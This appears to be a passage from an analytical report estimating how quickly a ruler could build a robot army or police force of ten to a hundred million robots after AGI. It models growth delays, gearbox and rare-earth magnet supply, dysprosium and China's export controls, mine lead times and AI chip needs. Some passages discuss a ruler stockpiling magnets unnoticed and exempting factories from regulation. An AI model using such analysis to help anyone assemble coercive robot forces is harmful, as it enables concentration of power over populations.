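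Binder disagrees about what holds growth back. He argues that today's economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce because extra factories would have no workers. South Korea also had a limited number of workers, so its record does not refute him. But this means his result depends entirely on accounting tables. If the tables omit something that fast growth needs, no historical case would reveal the mistake.

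### Why delays limit fast growth

Waiting for new factories costs more the faster an economy grows, because the money tied up in construction could otherwise have been multiplying.

A simple model makes the effect clear. Suppose each unit of equipment makes new equipment at a rate of a per year, and new equipment starts working L years after it is made. The equipment that starts work today therefore comes from the smaller stock that existed L years ago. If the stock grows at the rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate must satisfy

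g = a·e^(−gL)

With no delay, g equals a. The table shows what happens with an average delay of six months.

| Rate at which equipment makes more equipment, a | Growth rate, g | Doubling time with the delay | Doubling time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 11.8 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 1.13 | 7.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 10 | 2.65 | 3.1 months | 0.8 months |

Doubling equipment productivity, a, from 1 to 2 raises the growth rate by only about 60 percent, and a tenfold increase less than quadruples it. Doubling the growth rate exactly requires both doubling a and halving L.

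Delays in building and starting up plants weaken the argument that superhuman AI would make robot production surge within months. AI might get far more out of each machine and could shorten these delays, but it could not remove the steps that depend on chemistry or transport. Concrete would still have to harden, and a new plant would still have to work up to full production.

### Faster growth from different production methods

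Binder's first calculation uses the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy with expensive human workers. He argues that a robot economy would change these methods and grow considerably faster. In the third part of his series, he considers only methods that already exist or once existed, and his central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

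The change he trusts most is for automated firms to stop paying for things needed only because people work there, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With fast construction, this change alone brings the growth rate to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of nine and a half months.

Three other changes raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41. The owners would run every plant more like today's best plants. They would build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. They would also use more robots and fewer specialised machines, because robot labour would cost about 8 percent of current wages.

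Binder also considers bringing back old methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. Modern mills save on workers, which makes sense only while workers are expensive. American industry's maximum rate of self-reproduction has more than halved since 1947 because newer methods save labour but need more machinery. Growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year in his model when each of 97 comparable products can be made with methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, and all the other changes are included except the shift towards more labour.

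The larger gains rest on weaker evidence, so a doubling time of eight months is easier to defend than one of four. The limits on how cheaply each type of equipment could be built came from Claude, an AI model, and Binder says no measurements support them. Comparing machinery across decades is also difficult, because a machine made in 1987 may not do the same job as one made in 2017. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of scarcer resources, and all these rates apply only if nobody consumes any of the output.

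### Experience and acceleration

Growth could also speed up as manufacturers learn. An experience curve describes how much unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number can grow twice as fast. They had no reliable data for robots, so they gathered figures from other industries.

| Industry | Doublings of production before cost halves |
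|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

They expect from these figures that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The figure for robots deserves little weight because ARK Invest did not publish its data. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy measure research spending rather than units made, so they apply to robots only if research grows in step with production.

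If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the one before. The next table shows how much this acceleration could matter by giving the time for ten doublings when the first takes a year. The last column uses the delay equation with an average delay of three months, starting from the same one-year doubling. All the times are this report's own calculations.

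| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Ten doublings, no delay | Ten doublings, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Never doubles | 10 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 6.4 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |

The fastest case without a delay is impossible in practice. Its tenth doubling would take 17 hours, less time than a ship needs to carry parts across an ocean. Adding the delay lengthens that doubling to about two and a half weeks, which still seems far too short for steel machines.

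Building a force of ten million robots takes only five or six doublings, so acceleration would shorten the build-up less than these figures suggest. In the base case, the growth time is 5.2 years without acceleration, 3.8 years with acceleration after every three doublings of output, and 4.3 years with acceleration after every five.

Even this may be too optimistic. Binder's results imply that cheaper robots alone would hardly speed up self-reproduction. Making all labour free, including that of robots, raises his estimated growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. The growth rate would double only if buildings, machine tools and power stations also became much easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any type of equipment with a slower experience curve could hold back the rest. Humanoid makers could double their cumulative production five times while the world's stock of power stations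 barely changed, so power station builders would learn much less than humanoid makers.

AI might learn more than human engineers from each robot it builds. If it always learned ten times as much, it would reach any given cost after a tenth of the production. That would be a large one-time gain, after which costs would fall along the same curve as before. For growth to keep accelerating faster than under human engineers, the AI's advantage would have to increase as the technology matured.

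Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots, or of much smaller machines, could eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They expect those speeds only after production has grown about a billionfold. A ruler could have a hundred million robots long before then.

### Tasks people must still do, regulation and consumption

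If some jobs resist automation, Binder argues, people freed from all the other jobs could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of workers. That covers most of the build-up in the base case.

His reply works if the remaining tasks are easy to learn and people can do them in the right place. A workforce of a few thousand specialists who install chip-making equipment would be harder to expand than one of general labourers. People also go home at night, so one human step in each process could keep plants on their current schedules. If it did, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.56, and the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 1.2 years. The workers doing those steps could also still strike.

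Another objection is that companies take years to adopt new technology. Binder thinks a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair answer about the date of the industrial explosion, but slow adoption still matters for the lag after AGI. Three years of it would extend an eight-year lag to eleven. A government could avoid some of this delay by placing its own orders, though its suppliers would still have to learn to use the robots.

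Regulation could slow construction or ban it. Binder expects bans to fail because factories would move to the next state or country, and any country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them. According to the notes to Moorhouse's interview with him, production would still double roughly every year under heavy regulation. Binder's own figures for delays suggest somewhat slower doubling. If the average delay before buildings became useful were two years, which means about four years of construction, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 per year and the economy would double every 17 months.

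Competition between countries makes a lasting worldwide ban unlikely, but a shorter delay could matter because legislatures might need only two or three years to write rules for military robots. A ruler who wanted a robot force could exempt the factories building it from ordinary regulations, so these would slow him mainly if courts, local governments or foreign suppliers could enforce them against him.

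People will also want to consume some of what robots make. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He expects competition to make most owners reinvest more than half. Take two countries of equal size that could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. This pressure to reinvest is strongest between rival states. A ruler without serious rivals could let people consume more, and might need to, to prevent unrest before the robots were ready.

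### Moving from human workers to robots

Robots could take over their own assembly lines early. If each robot did the work of four people, 20,000 to 40,000 robots could build and run the factories for ten million humanoids a year. This would not speed up production much, because finding assembly workers is not the main difficulty. To change the growth rate of the whole system, robots would also have to work in mines, foundries, machine shops and power-station construction. Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten the build-up only after the first few waves of production.

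Growth could even slow down in between. Ten million robots a year would cost roughly as much as the entire annual output of the American machinery industry. A robot industry of that size could no longer expand just by outbidding other buyers for machinery and metal, because the makers of those inputs would have to grow too.

The staged version of the formula can represent this change. Suppose output starts at 200,000 robots a year and doubles every eight months until it reaches two million, then doubles every 1.2 years, which is Binder's figure including mining costs and delays. Building ten million robots would take 4.3 years in total. Using the average of the two doubling times throughout would give 4.9 years, because it makes the early growth too slow.

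The next table keeps the same first stage and changes only the doubling time after output reaches two million. It assumes no part runs short. All the growth times are this report's calculations.

| Doubling time in the second stage | Growth time for 10 million robots | Growth time for 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (new production methods) | 3.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 1.2 years (2017 methods, with mining costs and delays) | 4.3 years | 8.1 years |
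| 2.2 years (the same, with consumption) | 4.9 years | 11.1 years |

The speed of self-reproduction changes the growth time for ten million robots by little more than a year, because people build much of the industrial capacity before robots take over. The difference rises to almost six years for a hundred million robots. The debate about how fast an automated economy could grow therefore matters most for a country of China's size or for a world police force.

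## Gears, motors and rare-earth magnets

The growth times so far assume that robot makers can always buy the parts they need. If a part runs short, yearly output stops rising at the supply ceiling, C. One formula gives the ceiling for any part or material:

C = Q × m × f ÷ q

- Q is the world's current yearly output of the part or material.
- m is the factor by which suppliers can expand that output.
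- f is the share that robot makers can get.
- q is the amount that goes into one robot.

The world makes about three million planetary gearboxes, a type of reducer, each year. The humanoid that Denain and Rivière use for their estimates needs six, so today's output is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if no other customers get any. If other customers keep half, the limit is 250,000.

These other customers matter less as production expands. If suppliers raise output tenfold and existing customers keep buying as many gearboxes as the world makes today, nine-tenths of the new total is left for robots, enough for at most 4.5 million humanoids a year.

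The most serious mistake is to leave m at 1, which treats today's output as permanent. In the base case, a permanent ceiling of 500,000 robots a year would stretch the growth time from 5.2 years to about 20. But the output of a specialised part is often small only because few people have ordered it. According to *Rare Earth Elements*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency, sales of electric cars rose from 300,000 in 2014 to over 17 million in 2024, doubling every 21 months. A forecast that capped sales at the 2014 supply of electric car motors divided by the number in each car would have missed nearly all of that growth.

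### Why reducers run out first

Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids a year the world's current output of each part could support if robot makers got all of it. The last column is this report's calculation of the expansion needed to support 7.1 million humanoids a year, the rate that the base-case factories reach when the fleet passes ten million.

| Part | Humanoids a year at current output | Expansion needed |
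|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 14 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 14 times |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million | 7 times |
| Torque sensors, which measure the load on a joint | 1.25 million | 6 times |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure its angle | 1.25 million | 6 times |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | 5 times |
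| Lead screws and ball screws, which do the same job | 2.5 million | 3 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 1.6 times |

Most other parts are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras.

Reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, run out first because each humanoid needs many of them and world production is small. Each major joint needs one because an electric motor spins fast but has little torque. The reference humanoid has six planetary reducers, used in joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The ceiling in the table implies that it also has about twelve strain-wave reducers, which are compact enough for wrists and fingers. Planetary and cycloidal reducers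 run out at the same level of robot output, so expanding the supply of only one would not raise that limit.

More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière's humanoid has simple hands, but they estimate that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) per hand. They think the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if much of the industry built such hands. If it tripled from 22 to 66 and all the extra reducers were strain-wave gears, today's output would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids a year. Even that may be too high, because finger gears are much smaller than the ones suppliers are equipped to make.

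A ruler could avoid this problem by accepting simple grippers. A two-armed robot on wheels would also eliminate most of the leg joints, and with them many of the scarce planetary reducers.

Reducer suppliers can also expand. Reducers need micrometre tolerances, a thousand times looser than the nanometre tolerances of chip-making, and don't require clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers accept lower profits than the established Japanese firms and invest aggressively. They also work close to the companies that assemble and buy robots, so they can test and change designs faster. Given current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think output could plausibly grow 10 to 30 times if demand jumped, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

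The lower end of that range, a tenfold increase in three years, seems realistic. It means doubling every 11 months, which is slower than American aircraft production grew in the Second World War. A thirtyfold increase means doubling every seven months. Among the wartime cases, only American tanks and synthetic rubber grew faster than that. In the base case, reducer output would only have to double every 16 months to grow fourteenfold by the time the fleet reached ten million.

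Other robots have higher production ceilings than humanoids. A quadruped needs four planetary reducers and no cycloidal ones, so today's supply of planetary reducers would support 750,000 quadrupeds a year. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030, three years after a jump in demand. Small drones need no precision reducers, and 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable by the same date. Propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually limit drone production. A ruler could not reach the quadruped and humanoid ceilings at the same time, because both robots use planetary reducers.

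### Magnets for ten million humanoids

Most of the strong, compact motors in robots use neodymium magnets, which also contain iron and boron. An electric car's drive motor contains 2 to 4 kilograms of them. Reliable figures for humanoids are scarce, but a similar amount is plausible. If each of the 22 geared joints had a motor with 100 grams of magnet, the robot would need 2.2 kilograms. The calculations below assume 3 kilograms, with a range of 2 to 4.

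The world made roughly 250,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2024. This is an estimate from other IEA figures, since the IEA does not give the total. Demand for the four rare earths used in these magnets was about 90,000 tonnes that year, and rare earths make up a little under a third of a magnet's weight. That would be enough for about 285,000 tonnes of magnets, but some of it went into ceramics, displays and other products.

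Ten million humanoids would need 30,000 tonnes of magnets, or 12 percent of one year's world output. The total could range from 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes, depending on how much each robot uses. That is a small amount if the robots are built over several years. The world's entire magnet output would be enough for 83 million humanoids a year, so the supply of reducers would limit production long before the supply of magnets did. A force of a hundred million would need 300,000 tonnes, more than the world makes in a year.

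Cost would not be much of an obstacle either. At average 2024 prices, the rare earths in one humanoid would cost about $60, or 0.2 percent of a $30,000 robot. Anadolu's *Why the IEA says critical minerals have become a $6.5 trillion economic security risk* reports that the heavier rare earths cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. If all the rare earths in a robot cost five times as much, its price would rise by about 1 percent. Robot makers could therefore outbid most other customers, provided suppliers were allowed to sell to them.

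### Dysprosium and its substitutes

Figures for total magnet tonnage don't show the shortage of one ingredient, dysprosium. Neodymium magnets weaken as they heat up, so manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium to prevent this. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts dysprosium at 2 to 4 percent of the weight of magnets that have to work at high temperatures. At 3 percent, a humanoid with 3 kilograms of these magnets needs 90 grams of dysprosium, and ten million humanoids need 900 tonnes.

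Mines cannot produce dysprosium by itself, because rare earths occur together in fixed proportions and dysprosium is only a small part of the mixture. Binder estimates that each additional tonne requires mining and processing 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths. An additional 900 tonnes would therefore require 45,000 to 90,000 tonnes, between an eighth and a quarter of what the world mined in 2024. Much of the rest would be cerium and lanthanum, which already sell for little. The best dysprosium deposits are clays in southern China and Myanmar. According to the IEA, the two countries mined about 83 percent of the world's heavy magnet rare earths in 2024, and Myanmar alone mined over 40 percent.

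Each substitute has a drawback. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they hold only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size, so a ferrite motor would have to be bigger and heavier to produce the same torque. A wheeled robot could carry the extra weight more easily than a humanoid, and a small drone might be too heavy to fly. Samarium-cobalt magnets resist heat very well, but China requires an export licence for samarium, as it does for dysprosium. Some magnet makers began switching from dysprosium to holmium in 2025, and China then announced controls on holmium too.

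Manufacturers can also use less rare-earth material. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan worked with its industry to cut rare-earth demand by 30 percent, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. A robot builder could use magnets with less dysprosium by keeping the motors cool, though the robot might then have to pause after heavy work.

Known reserves of rare earths exceed 90 million tonnes, more than 230 years of production at the 2024 rate. China has about half of them, and Brazil has nearly a quarter. In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of sintered magnets, the type used in high-performance motors. Mediafax's *China are o armă economică ce poate afecta Europa și SUA* reports that new refineries in the United States and Malaysia cut China's share of rare-earth refining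 to 85 percent in 2025, and that planned projects could reduce it to 70 percent by 2035.

### China's export controls

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and samarium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some foreign carmakers cut production or briefly closed plants. China later granted licences and exports recovered. Over the whole year it exported 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, almost twice what ten million humanoids would need.

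Elon Musk told investors in April 2025 that the controls had also disrupted work on Tesla's Optimus robot, because the motors in its arms use permanent magnets. Tesla still began production in October 2026, though it is unclear how much the controls delayed the programme. Musk also said that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes. A government building a robot army could not honestly give those assurances.

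In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, adding holmium, four other elements and equipment for processing rare earths. The controls also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology, so a foreign robot maker could have needed China's permission to sell a robot. China suspended these rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met.

That suspension was due to end in November 2026. On 9 November China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The wider US-China trade truce expires the same day. The suspension never covered the April 2025 licences, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that they remain in force.

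Military buyers face stricter rules. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says that China still prohibits exports of controlled minerals to American military users. The United States also has its own restriction. From 1 January 2027, magnets in American defence equipment may not contain material mined or processed in China, according to *Zeitdruck bei schweren Seltenen Erden* (2026), a German investment article. A US president could waive this restriction, but China's export ban would still apply.

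Japan's recent experience suggests how much a shortage of dysprosium could limit the number of robots a country can build. In January 2026 China tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) reports that Japan imported only 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw material in the first half of the year, with none from China in four of the six months. At 90 grams per robot, 13 tonnes is enough for about 144,000 humanoids, assuming carmakers get none.

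A ruler who planned ahead could get around the controls by stockpiling. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* puts rare earths at about 40 percent of the cost of a magnet. On that basis, the 30,000 tonnes for ten million humanoids would cost about $1.6 billion at 2024 prices, or about half a percent of the $300 billion for the robots. But it would be difficult to buy that much without China noticing and refusing further licences.

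### Magnet plants outside China

Two large plants outside China began operating in 2025. MP Materials, an American mining company, runs one in the United States, and Neo Performance Materials, a Canadian company, runs the other in Estonia. The table lists the largest new plants and expansions that the IEA expects to be producing by 2035.

| Plant and company | Country | Expected additional output by 2035, tonnes a year |
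|---|---|---|
| Polaris (Vulcan Elements) | United States | 7,000 |
| San Marcos (Noveon Magnetics) | United States | 5,600 |
| 10X (MP Materials) | United States | 4,900 |
| Que Son (Star Group) | Vietnam | 4,900 |
| Stillwater (USA Rare Earth) | United States | 3,500 |
| Narva (Neo Performance Materials) | Estonia | 2,800 |
| Lacq (USA Rare Earth) | France | 2,650 |
| Independence (MP Materials) | United States | 2,100 |

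The IEA labels these figures as tonnes of rare earths, but they are almost certainly tonnes of finished magnet or alloy, because they add up to far more than the 18,000 tonnes of rare earths it expects from all such projects. All the projects announced by early 2026 would make about 57,000 tonnes in 2035, the same amount that China exported in 2025.

These dates could slip because few companies outside China can turn refined oxides into the metal that magnet makers need, and only a handful sell the specialised equipment for doing so. Buyers can wait several years for some of the machines. China's October export controls, which are suspended, would also restrict this equipment if they took effect.

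The next table shows how many humanoids the magnet output could supply, at three kilograms of magnets each. China's row takes its 94 percent share of the estimated 250,000 tonnes a year, and the American row adds up the five American plants above. All the results are this report's own calculations.

| Source of magnets | Tonnes a year | Humanoids a year if robots get every magnet | Humanoids a year if robots get a tenth |
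|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2024 | 235,000 | 78 million | 7.8 million |
| All other countries, 2024 | 15,000 | 5 million | 500,000 |
| New American capacity, 2035 | 23,000 | 7.7 million | 770,000 |

A Chinese ruler could complete the base-case build-up with a tenth of China's magnets. An American ruler without Chinese magnets would need over 90 percent of the new American output in 2035 to reach the same rate, and cars, missiles and wind turbines need those magnets too. The United States could buy some from Japan, the second-largest producer, but Japan is itself short of dysprosium.

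The supply ceiling therefore depends on who is building the army. World output is the right figure for a ruler who controls the main suppliers or can count on buying from them. Anyone else has to calculate Q separately for each part, using the output of their own country and its reliable allies. In a conflict with China, American robot makers could probably still get reducers from Japanese firms, but they would find Chinese dysprosium much harder to replace.

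### What higher mining costs do to growth

Robots need little metal compared with what the world already mines. Ten million humanoids at 80 kilograms each would weigh 800,000 tonnes. If a tenth of that were copper, the copper would equal 0.3 percent of a year's world production.

But if the whole economy doubled every year, miners would have to turn to poorer deposits. Copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. If ore holds half as much metal, a mine has to process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. To test the effect, Binder raised the amount of equipment that mines need per unit of output and recalculated how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With no increase in equipment, the growth rate is 0.79 a year.

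| Type of mining | Growth rate if equipment needs double | If they rise fivefold | If they rise tenfold | Doubling time after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 11 months |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 12 months |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 20 months |
| All mining together | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 26 months |

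Growth barely slows if copper, nickel, lead and zinc take more equipment per tonne to mine, because mining these metals uses so little of the economy's equipment. A tenfold rise is also more than Binder expects. He estimates that copper would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne in an economy twice today's size and 3.3 times as much in one ten times larger. Manufacturers could also replace much of the copper with aluminium. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

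Oil and gas cause most of the slowdown when all mining gets more expensive. Binder calculates that oil would run out before the economy reached five times its present size, so a long expansion would have to switch to other energy. The growth rate would be 0.50 per year (a doubling time of 17 months) with nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030, and 0.45 (18 months) with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Switching to either is better than paying ten times as much for oil and gas. Ten million robots could probably be built before energy mattered much, but it could slow the later stages of a build-up to a hundred million.

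The test is weak evidence about dysprosium, however, because Binder's model measures mining in dollars, and the dysprosium market is so small that even a complete halt in supply would barely change the model's growth rate. The model also assumes that a mine costing ten times as much still opens on time.

### How long mines take to open

The IEA puts the average lead time for newly announced rare-earth mines at around eight years. For mines in general, exploration and feasibility studies typically take more than ten years. Planning and permits then take 1.8 years and construction 2.6, so a mine takes 4.4 years to open if geologists have already studied the deposit. Critics of fast-growth forecasts argue that an economy cannot double every year if its mines take this long to open.

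The usual reply is that builders can open many mines at once. If demand doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, they can start enough mines today to supply eight times the present demand, then do the same again three years later. Long construction times then mean that builders have to plan further ahead, but don't by themselves limit how fast production grows.

This works only once the first new mines open, which takes at least three years for a programme that starts from scratch. Until then, manufacturers must rely on existing mines, mines already under construction, stockpiles, scrap and material that other customers give up. The early years therefore depend on how far the build-up's needs exceed this supply.

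Today's magnet supply is probably enough for ten million robots. After three years of base-case growth, factories make 1.6 million humanoids a year, which takes 2 percent of today's magnet output. When the fleet reaches ten million, production takes 8.5 percent. A ruler with access to the world's magnets could build the fleet without any new mines, although dysprosium might be in short supply. A ruler cut off from China would have to wait for new mines and refineries, and building many at once would not make the first one open sooner.

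Building a hundred million robots would require new rare-earth mines. In the base case, humanoid makers would be using a tenth of today's magnet output after about 5.4 years and more than four-fifths about three years later, when the fleet was complete. Mines that take 4.4 years to plan and build would open in time if work on them began when the expansion did, but those that take eight years would be late unless the ruler started them while engineers were still designing the robot.

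Growth in the whole economy puts far more strain on mines. Binder estimates that an economy twice the present size would require another 800 million tonnes of copper, as much as people have mined in all of history. Mining that much would take 35 years at the current rate of 23 million tonnes a year. To do it in four years, mines would have to average almost nine times their present output, and new mines would produce nothing for most of that time. These figures exaggerate the problem, since fast growth mainly expands heavy industry rather than houses and shops, and aluminium can replace some of the copper. But according to Anadolu, the IEA expects copper supply to fall short of demand until 2035, by as much as a quarter, even without an industrial explosion. The whole economy therefore looks unlikely to double every year in the first three or four years, even if robot production doubles faster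 than that.

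## Chips for control

A robot army also needs processors to run the AI that controls it. Computing is an input like gearboxes or dysprosium, so the same formula gives its supply ceiling. The amount each robot needs, q, is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much computing it takes to do a police officer's job.

### On board or in a data center

The processors can sit inside the robot or in a data center that the robot reaches by radio. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that robots have no onboard computers and that data centers do all their computing. This uses chips efficiently, because while one robot charges, another can use its share of the computing capacity. Under the assumptions for the target fleet, only about two-thirds of all the robots ever built are on duty at once, and the data centers need to serve only those.

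The radio link is the weak point. An enemy can jam it, saboteurs can cut the cables behind it, and a failure at one data center could stop thousands of robots. Delay is a problem even when the network works. The legged robot in Berman and colleagues' tests needed a command every 12 milliseconds, and a round trip over a mobile network often takes longer than that. A practical robot would probably handle balance and reflexes on board and leave slower decisions, such as which flat to search, to a data center. Robots that had to keep working under jamming would need to make those decisions on board too.

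Some robot computers are already fast enough to be useful. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, designed for humanoids, went on sale in 2025 for about $3,500. It is advertised at about 2 PFLOP/s (one PFLOP/s is 10^15 calculations a second), but that figure is for very coarse 4-bit numbers and counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. With 8-bit numbers and no skipping, its speed is about 0.5 PFLOP/s. Two of them would give a robot 1 PFLOP/s for $7,000, about a quarter of the price of a $30,000 robot. They would also draw up to 260 watts, almost as much as the 300 watts that Todd gives for Tesla's humanoid, so a battery charge would last little more than half as long.

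### Chips for ten million robots

One PFLOP/s is also the researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. His plausible range runs from 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s. Binder, who uses the central figure, points out that AI built for a particular task can often manage with less. For ten million robots, the calculation is:

1. At 1 PFLOP/s each, the robots need 10^22 calculations a second.
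2. Binder's standard server has eight chips and a speed of 30 PFLOP/s. The fleet needs about 330,000 of them, or 2.7 million chips.
3. The 30 PFLOP/s appears to include skipped multiplications. Without them, an NVIDIA H100, the chip in Binder's server, does about 2 PFLOP/s, which raises the total to five million chips.

Five million is the better number to compare with supply. Analysts count AI chips in H100 equivalents, and Voronoi's *Ranked* explains that this unit measures 8-bit speed without skipping.

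Companies had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million were added that year. Sales were still rising at the end of the year. The suppliers Voronoi counted shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter, of which NVIDIA shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5 percent.

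Ten million robots at 1 PFLOP/s each would therefore need almost a third of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, or a little over three months of production at that quarter's rate. If the stock triples again in 2026, the same robots would need about a tenth of it.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of computing per robot. All the results are this report's own arithmetic.

| Computing per robot | Chips for ten million robots (H100 equivalents) | Compared with chips running at the end of 2025 | Robots a year from all of 2025's chip output | Robots a year from a tenth of it |
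|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 50,000 | 0.3% | 2.6 billion | 260 million |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 5 million | 31% | 26 million | 2.6 million |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 50 million | 3 times as many | 2.6 million | 260,000 |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 500 million | 31 times as many | 260,000 | 26,000 |

The base case ends with production of 7.1 million robots a year. The world's entire 2025 chip output would support that rate only if each robot needed no more than about 3.7 PFLOP/s. If robots got a tenth of those chips, the limit would be about 0.4 PFLOP/s per robot. At 100 PFLOP/s per robot, the base case would need 27 times as many chips a year as the world made in 2025.

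Cost and electricity use rise in proportion to the computing each robot needs. Binder estimates that an eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, and uses about 12 kilowatts. At 1 PFLOP/s per robot, the computing for ten million robots would cost about $270 billion, nearly as much as the robots themselves, and draw 7.5 gigawatts. At 100 PFLOP/s per robot, it would cost $27 trillion, nearly a year of US economic output.

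A robot may need more or fewer chips than these figures suggest. The figures assume each chip runs at its maximum speed, which real programs rarely reach. Epoch AI cautions that H100 equivalents work best as a measure for training AI models, where calculation speed is usually the limit. A chip controlling a robot may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the robot would then need more chips. But computing costs may also fall as fast as Binder expects. If better software cut the computing needed tenfold during the three years of robot design, a robot that would have needed 100 PFLOP/s when AGI arrived would need 10 PFLOP/s when expansion began.

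### Can money speed up chipmaking?

Binder's growth calculation led to a dispute about chips in the comments on his series. One critic thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be harder than anything else in an industrial explosion. Chipmaking is unusually complex and has long lead times, and he was not sure that a huge increase in spending could overcome these obstacles. He still expected fairly fast growth overall, and conceded that a chip shortage might appear only after several doublings.

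Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic prices, and that builders can compensate for long lead times by expanding the industry more. In his fastest-growing economy, data centers account for only 0.5 percent of output. Another reply was that the most advanced chips may be hard to scale up, but chips with larger features should be much easier.

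Binder's argument is about the long run, when the economy already has the right mix of industries. The critic's objection is strongest in the first years, when chip output depends on plants that already exist or are under construction. Both could be right, because building many chip plants at once, like building many mines, does not make the first one open sooner. Binder also conceded that his model of the transition might not show a chip bottleneck even if there is one, because it counts chips as part of a larger sector.

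An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant gives the most detailed account of the delays. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, he writes that a leading plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. The plant needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs about $300 million, and delivery takes 12 to 18 months.

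Once a plant is finished, engineers still have to get it to make working chips. Thousands of production steps affect one another in ways nobody can fully simulate. For example, a change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350. Engineers therefore run silicon wafers through the whole process, look for faults, adjust the machines and try again. One run can take months, and leading plants have typically needed one to two years of this. AGI could analyse each run almost instantly, but it would still have to wait for the next one.

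He concludes that AGI would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14 percent a year to only about 17 or 18 percent, even with capable humanoid robots. Robots would add little because chip plants already run automatically except for maintenance and repairs. Capacity doubles every 5.3 years at 14 percent growth and every 4.2 years at 18 percent.

His account of the delays is more convincing than his growth figure, which he calls a guess. He adds 20 to 30 percent to an industry forecast made for ordinary demand, but a government building an army could order far more plants than chip companies now plan. He says he would change his mind if AGI helped ASML go from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Western artillery shell production grew about that fast during the war in Ukraine, although production of EUV machines is much harder to scale up.

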